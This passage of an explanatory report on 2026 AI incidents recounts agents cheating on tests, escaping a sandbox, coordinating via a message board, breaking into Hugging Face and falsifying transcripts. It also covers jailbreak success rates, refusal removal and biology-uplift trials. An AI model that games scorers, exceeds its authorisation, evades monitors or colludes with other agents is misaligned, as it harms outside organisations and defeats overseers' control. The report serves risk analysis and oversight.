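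Even rare damage adds up over enough sessions. At the rate in that study, a hypothetical million sessions a day would produce about 530 cases of hard-to-reverse damage daily. Because that rate is based on only 11 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 270 to 960. Developers who publish their logs may also not be typical. Most of the cases would be small, such as a lost afternoon's work, and would affect unrelated projects that could recover separately.

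Unreviewed code could do more harm because its faults can stay hidden. In 41% of sessions in *SWE-chat*, agents wrote virtually all the code that developers saved to their projects. Some developers will have read that code carefully, but reviewing takes time, and people use agents partly to save time. The study also found that agents introduced more security vulnerabilities than human programmers did.

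The fault in the shipping function is a fast-feedback failure because anyone who opened the file would see it in seconds. But if nobody reads the file, the shop may find out only when its accounts don't balance. If the agent had instead hard-coded the result of a security check, the first person to notice could be an attacker. Passing tests make such faults more likely to go unnoticed, because developers use them to decide which code they don't need to inspect.

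Cheating also makes it harder to know how capable a model is. Before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, METR (2026) tried to measure its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

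The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. It was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on scores on other benchmarks, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

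## How did AI agents under test come to break into real organisations?

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they found a way out of the environment that was supposed to isolate them. Agents had been leaving traces of unusual behaviour in OpenAI's systems since April, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

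### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to break in and retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, so it switches off the filters that normally block risky hacking. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes an isolated environment with no direct internet access, where agents could install software from a shared internal package store.

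OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records over six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

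Some of the tasks had no proper solution. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The test's creators estimate that about 30–40% cannot be solved through the intended weakness. Both figures could be right if models sometimes retrieved the correct flag by another route.

When agents began to communicate with each other, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the 22% that were unsolved. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. This fits the pattern seen in coding agents, which have the most reason to cheat on tasks they can't do.

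### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's records show an agent writing an unauthorised file to the package store on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, gradually turning the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time, according to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

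On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept using the store so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. Responders then discovered that agents had taken control of it, 76 days after the first unauthorised file. OpenAI staff had already seen signs of the problem at least twice, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

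OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the known flaws and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board. About 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet through it again. Later that day they also found a new way to leave messages. After the repairs, the models still looked for such routes, as they had learned to do.

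### From cheating to an attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new tests. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Over the next few days, roughly 1,200 agents joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of all the agents, but most of those that found the board took part in what followed.

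Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task, according to a summary of the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right one without breaking into anything. But they had also read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any improperly obtained flag.

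OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have got full marks that evening by submitting the flags, in which case the attack on Hugging Face might never have happened. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to make a cheated answer look legitimate. They tried to swap the programs they were supposed to attack for easier ones, learn how the scorer worked, and alter the records of their own actions. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

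Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold useful records of earlier tests. On 10 July, one found and shared login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Early the next morning, it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server return confidential data. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

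That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended these agents' runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

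### What the agents reached

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for cloud services, databases, the company's private network and its internal messaging system. They also copied private data, including a 731 MB file from a user's account. On 13 July, they changed a private repository and proposed an edit to Hugging Face's code, but nobody merged or released the edit.

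Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models or datasets, and says the company's published software was clean. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. The agents also misused an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and broke into software that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

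An intruder who wanted to spread malicious software could have done far more harm with the same access, because many people build on the models and datasets that Hugging Face hosts. An employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, they read 956 secrets from a service that stores passwords and keys, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with monitoring, but agents trying to avoid detection would have had a reason to do so.

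### Did they want the answers or the scorer?

After reconstructing about 17,600 actions, Hugging Face believes the agents' whole intrusion was an attempt to "steal the test solutions" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They had a model analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Most agents had more than one reason:

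| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever was there | 44 |
| Follow an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The same analysis identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

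This is more direct evidence than Hugging Face had, because the company could see what the agents did on its servers but not what they had written beforehand. The agents' situation also fits the investigators' view. They already had the flags but lacked a way to get a cheated answer past the scorer they imagined. Many also believed their tasks were impossible, in which case Hugging Face could have no genuine solution for them to steal.

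The exact percentages are less reliable, because the investigators didn't have time to check the model's classifications carefully and found the two main motives hard to separate. For example, a record of an earlier test could contain a solution and also show how the scorer had judged it.

The disagreement matters for preventing another attack. If agents were only looking for solutions, a developer could remove much of their reason to attack by keeping solutions off the internet. That wouldn't help against agents trying to learn how a scorer works. Removing the impossible tasks would help in either case.

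### How far reward hacking explains it

OpenAI classifies the behaviour as reward hacking, which describes the agents' aim well, and found that training had strengthened the habit. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly. OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that cheating and this sort of unauthorised probing both became more common as it went on.

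Reward hacking explains less well why agents helped each other. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to risk failing its task to help other agents learn something, yet some agreed to experiments that were almost certain to end their chances of success. Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own score, so they may have seen little to lose. OpenAI attributes the cooperation to a habit its models learned while using an official tool and then carried over to unauthorised channels.

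Many agents also had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents often joined in hoping to find something interesting to share. So reward hacking explains why agents began looking for a way around the test, but their persistence and cooperation help explain how the search turned into an attack by 700 of them. Developers can't simply train these qualities away, because customers will pay for agents that keep working on a hard problem and divide up the work.

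The agents generally knew that they were exceeding their instructions. Their written reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues examined, is evidence against Fortune's earlier suggestion, in July, that they might not have considered their actions cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. A third carried on but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Such hesitation rarely stopped an agent from taking part.

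OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That combination wasn't rare in OpenAI's research environment, though it may be across all uses of AI. Agents had built a message board and reached the internet in May, during training runs unrelated to ExploitGym, and they did both again after OpenAI rebuilt the store.

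### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within about two days, using a system in which a language model sorts security alerts. When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the requests were blocked by the models' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. On 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, though it didn't know whose system it was.

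The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems set off an alert, and the investigation led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July. OpenAI might have taken longer to discover that role if its agents had stopped after the attack on Hugging Face.

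OpenAI then had to find every copy of the research model. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but found another version still running on 29 July. Removal took more than a week, even though every copy was inside one company.

The evidence had been available all along, much of it in plain English, but there was far too much for people to read. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word). If each had two million tokens, reading them all would take one person about 65 years of full-time work. So the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to accept the perspective of the agents they were investigating.

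OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, in which AI systems read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI developed this monitoring knowing about the attack. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they had received an alert, understood where the activity came from and let the test continue.

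The agents were also learning to falsify the record of what they did. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they reviewed, misrepresented some of the agent's commands or their results. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' account of altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. If agents got better at such tampering, a failure could leave immediate signs that mislead the people who read them.

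### Other breaches in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

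The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in cyber tests. The report covers 122 test runs in July 2026 that used the live internet. Wijk and colleagues cite it as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the behaviour probably isn't specific to OpenAI's training.

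Another case, in June 2026, involved access to a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer, and the Medicare case was probably part of that activity.

The table shows how long each case took to become known. Intervals start from the first known act, and "by" marks the latest possible date.

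| Case | Act | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents misuse the package store | From 20 April | Signs around 26 May and on 27 June; takeover discovered 5 July (76 days) | By 26 August (about four months) |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, about 13 July (2 days); by OpenAI, 20 July (9 days) | By Hugging Face, 16 July (5 days); by OpenAI, 21 July (10 days) |
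| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July (three to four months) |
| Agents misbehave in UK institute's tests | July | By 26 August | By 26 August (under two months) |
| Access to Medicare portal | June | By September | September, if among the cases OpenAI disclosed (about three months) |

Hugging Face noticed quickest, perhaps because it was the victim and was already looking for intruders. OpenAI was looking for high scores on a hacking test, so much of what its agents did would have resembled the hacking it was trying to measure.

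These are only some of the known cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Like other collections of incidents, this count doesn't measure how often such behaviour occurs.

### Test systems and ordinary products

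The Hugging Face attack doesn't show that an ordinary customer's coding agent is likely to break into a company, because the agents in the attack had hacking tasks, very large budgets and none of the usual cyber filters, and most were copies of an unreleased model. After the attack, OpenAI found that its models' rate of compromising infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in its products. It also found that an optional feature, in which a second model reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

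Those results are preliminary, and OpenAI produced them itself. Even a hundredfold reduction can still leave many cases if people use agents often enough. If one run in 50 attacked infrastructure under test conditions, a hundredfold drop would leave one in 5,000, or 200 in a million runs of the same kind. The rate in everyday use should be much lower, because few customers give an agent an impossible hacking task and days to work on it.

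GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack was small, but it shows that the tendency wasn't confined to an experimental model. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. The public could use the same model, but with the filters and instructions that OpenAI had removed for ExploitGym.

An unreleased model can also harm people outside the company that built it. Developers test their most capable models before they know how those models behave, and they often remove safeguards to measure what the models can do. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and had no warning of it.

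## What can a jailbreak give an attacker, and how quickly is it closed?

A jailbreak lets a person who wants to cause harm get a model's help despite its safeguards, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked without being asked. A good jailbreak gives that person almost everything the model could do without safeguards. Developers can block a particular jailbreak soon after someone reports it, but expert testers keep finding new ones, and real attackers have no reason to report theirs.

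People have already used AI models in real cyberattacks. There is no public evidence that a model has helped anyone build a working biological weapon, but the largest laboratory experiment on how much a model would help tested models from mid-2025.

### The safeguards in the way

A company that hosts its own model usually protects it in layers. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also runs classifiers, which are separate models that check prompts and answers and can stop an exchange that looks dangerous. Staff and automated tools then search past conversations for misuse and ban accounts. Anthropic also lists access limits and payments to outsiders who report weaknesses among its defences against chemical and biological misuse.

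A jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer may not help an attacker much, because a serious project requires answers to dozens of questions. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous because it works across most forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies compares it to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate, harmful information.

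Developers could stop more jailbreaks by making models refuse more questions, but ordinary medicine relies on much of the same biology that can be dangerous. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Digital Trends, summarising a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The Journal also found that OpenAI's executives were reluctant to make models refuse large numbers of biology questions.

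Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless conversations than harmful ones, because harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 10 million biology conversations a day include 100 from people who mean harm. A classifier that blocks 95% of the harmful conversations and 0.4% of the others would block 95 harmful conversations and about 40,000 harmless ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, 86% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts written by a model succeeded against an unprotected version of Claude, compared with 4.4% against a version with classifiers. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. But a person who studies a particular system and adapts to it may have a higher success rate than attempts written in bulk.

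### What a tester sees and a developer doesn't

A tester who tries a jailbreak knows within minutes whether the model has refused, so a broken safeguard is a fast-feedback failure. The developer can start on a fix the same day the tester reports the jailbreak.

A real attacker doesn't send the developer such a report. The live safeguards miss a successful jailbreak, since the classifiers would have stopped the conversation if they had flagged it as dangerous. A later search of the logs may find it, but by then the attacker has the answer, and the developer can't see whether they used it or whether it worked.

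*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 89.6% of participants in an experiment said safeguards gave them little difficulty in getting information that could be used for good or harm. Researchers can't survey real attackers in this way.

The Wall Street Journal found that hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in summer 2025. Its investigation gives a rare view of what developers see in their logs. Biology and terrorism experts later read some of the conversations and judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that the experts thought a person with only high-school biology could follow some of the answers.

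These users may have included novelists, worried parents and people testing the chatbot out of curiosity, as well as some who meant harm. The experts judged the text of the answers, not whether a beginner could carry them out. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report them to US law enforcement, and no US law required it to. A ban stops a user from asking that company's model for more, but it also stops the company from seeing what the user does next. Unless someone else investigates, that most important question stays unanswered, even though the conversation is on file.

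### How long safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the most useful public measurements. The Institute's testers pose as attackers, usually with the developer's cooperation, and record how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one in every system they have tested. The jailbroken models answered nearly as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

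| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (older model) | Over 7 hours (newer model) |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (closed) |

In the first comparison, the institute's experts jailbroke the older model through a weakness that was already public, but they needed a new and complicated attack for the newer one. The newer model took roughly forty times as much effort, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. But the experts still needed only seven hours, about one working day, and an expert who finds a universal jailbreak can pass it to people who could never have found it themselves.

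The other two comparisons show that protection is uneven. Companies have put most of their protective effort into biology, and the institute found that effort matters more than the model's capability. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Protection can also weaken when a model does a different kind of work. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some settings where they operated a computer.

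Progress on biological misuse did not fully carry over to cyber misuse in 2026. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's system card, says OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that testers reported.

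OpenAI closed those jailbreaks before the public could use them, but each time the AI Security Institute found another in the next round. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours of expert time needed to find one may become less of a barrier.

In a July 2026 test, FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably enough to get help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break. Costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models, which would put the cheapest at about $140 or less.

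Researchers at Cisco got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports success rates of up to 88%.

Both results can be right, because Cisco counted potentially dangerous answers and FAR.AI looked for a method that works reliably. An attacker might easily get a worrying fact from a model and still find it hard to use the model for a whole project. FAR.AI's measure is closer to what a serious attacker needs. FAR.AI's most worrying result is the gap between models, since an attacker can choose whichever capable model is easiest to break.

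In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long sessions. The company bases this claim on its own tests and on a programme in which staff and outsiders look for jailbreaks, which it then fixes. Such a programme should stop known attacks, but it provides weaker evidence that the model resists attacks nobody has reported.

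### Why a low success rate isn't enough

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts sounds strong. But a user who fails can usually try again, and may need to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

*chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
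|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 36% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The first row uses the success rate from Anthropic's classifier test. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 16 attempts. At a 1% success rate, reaching an even chance takes 69 attempts. The attempts can also come from different people. If a thousand people each try once at a success rate of 0.1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

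Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a request that the model always refuses, so the formula can overstate the danger. It can also understate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance next time. Some of the researchers whose accounts Anthropic banned in 2026 found ways around the restrictions after the company's systems had blocked their first requests, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*.

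Account bans are useful because they limit *n*. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the account banned, and otherwise the attacker tries again. One of the two will happen eventually, and the chance that success comes first is

*p / (p + b) = 1% / (1% + 5%) ≈ 17%*

where *b* is the chance of a ban per attempt. Without bans, the attacker would be almost certain to succeed in the end. But someone who can open four accounts has a 52% chance, and someone with ten has an 84% chance. A ban therefore protects much better if the company can also stop the same person from coming back, for example by checking identities or payment details.

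One successful answer may also fall well short of what an attacker needs. If a project depends on ten answers and each has an 80% chance of being correct, all ten will be correct only about 11% of the time. An expert might notice which ones are wrong and ask again, but a beginner might not find out until the work fails, and might then not know which answer was wrong.

### Copies that nobody can patch

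All of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. An attacker can download an open-weight model and run it privately, which leaves the developer with no account to ban and no logs to search. The attacker can switch off any classifiers that came with the model, and basic techniques can remove its trained refusals using little compute. After that, the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak and can make unlimited attempts without anyone noticing.

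The developer can't patch those copies. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the old behaviour have no reason to install it.

In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two of the open-weight Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reports that the models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once the jailbreak worked, a model would even suggest other harmful topics without being asked.

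Garraghan says his company, Mindgard, told Moonshot about its findings on 27 July, according to ynet's *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת*. The BBC published Vallance's report 64 days later, on 29 September. At that point Moonshot was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard, and the press reports mention no fix. Moonshot welcomed outside testing but criticised Mindgard's decision to publish. Mindgard had withheld the main details of its method.

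According to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, Mindgard didn't establish whether the information would work, so it isn't clear how dangerous the answers were. Mindgard also sells security testing, so it gains from findings like this one. The slow response still matters even if the answers were inaccurate, because it shows how long a developer can take to deal with a report that might have been serious.

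If developers can't repair a released model, they have to make it safe before release. One approach is to remove harmful material from the training data so the model never learns it. The AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, but says it remains unclear how precise and effective the method is.

Strong safeguards on closed models may still give governments and companies time to prepare for capabilities they know are coming. The institute cites estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. This interval is sometimes called an adaptation buffer. As an example of preparation, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. However, most vaccines and laws take much longer than a few months to develop or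 pass.

### Could a beginner do the laboratory work?

The most important measure of a jailbreak is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. An accurate and alarming answer may provide little uplift if the same information is available in any university library.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in a physical laboratory of whether AI models help novices with biology tasks. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants spent up to eight weeks on tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks.

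The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial roughly measures what a person would gain from a successful jailbreak. Of the 77 people who had the models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who didn't (6.6%), a difference well within chance.

This is somewhat reassuring, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. It was planned around completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

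People with models did get further. They did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at the cell culture task, compared with 55% of those without models. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

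Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. That fits a common view that beginners trying to make biological weapons lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. If that view is right, better answers from a chatbot won't help them much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) challenges that reading. It examines the conversations and laboratory notebooks from one task that begins with planning on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 participants with models appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most of them had failed during the laboratory work. However, many of the 56 had ordered several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 people began the laboratory work with a plan that could have worked, and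 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

A better model could therefore have made a large difference on this task. If all 60 people who ordered materials had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly worded questions better.

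The biosecurity organisation SecureBio carried out this reanalysis with the research institute RAND. Scientists at SecureBio also doubt that inexperience was ever a strong defence. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. In Hong and colleagues' trial, beginners did find cell culture easier than the researchers had expected, but producing a virus was harder.

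The gains are much larger for tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang found that on eight sets of biology tasks of this kind, beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Beginners with models also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. In a study by the AI Security Institute, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan if they used a model rather than only the internet. Odds can make an effect sound bigger than it is. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had written a workable plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the group with a model had done so.

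Together, the experiments suggest that models help beginners a great deal with planning but, as of mid-2025, helped them only a little with carrying out the plan. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models had appeared by early November 2026. The institute says that beginners in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in cell culture and didn't find it.

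OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level that requires extra safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm. GPT-5.6 has the same rating. The rating reflects OpenAI's caution and shouldn't be read as a measure of how much the model would help an attacker.

Even a large laboratory effect might change the overall danger by less than one would expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. That makes sense if laboratory skill is one of several obstacles. An attacker also has to obtain materials and equipment, which Hong and colleagues provided, and avoid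 getting caught.

### Researchers who already have a laboratory

A model could be more useful to people who already know how to do the work. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London quoted by Digi24, says that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. The most detailed public cases of suspected biological misuse fit this description.

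Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which makes a pathogen more dangerous to study it. The users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) summarises the cases.

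Anthropic doesn't claim to have stopped a weapon. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, it withheld the researchers' names and countries partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do; scientists also do gain-of-function research to prepare for pandemics. Anthropic concludes from the cases that research groups with links to hostile states "routinely evade our access controls", but that the cases don't show an imminent threat from Claude.

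That admission matters for account bans, because a state laboratory can open new accounts as easily as anyone, or turn to another company's model or an open-weight one. It also has its own experts, so losing access to Claude might delay the project without stopping it. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis which argues that restricting information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter a state programme by other means.

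The evidence about lone attackers is even thinner. In 2025, police in India investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others used chatbots to look up how to make a toxin. Digi24 reports that it's unclear whether the answers helped. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, according to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He expects this could change as developers improve models built specifically for biological research.

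Testers may find a jailbreak within minutes, but the first clear sign that someone had used one to help make a weapon might be an outbreak, so nobody would want to learn by trial and error here. Whether such an attack could be decisive for a whole society depends on much more than the model.

### Cyberattacks with a model's help

Cyberattacks face fewer physical obstacles. An attacker doesn't need a laboratory and can test an attack immediately. A jailbroken coding agent can carry out the steps for the attacker as well as explain them.

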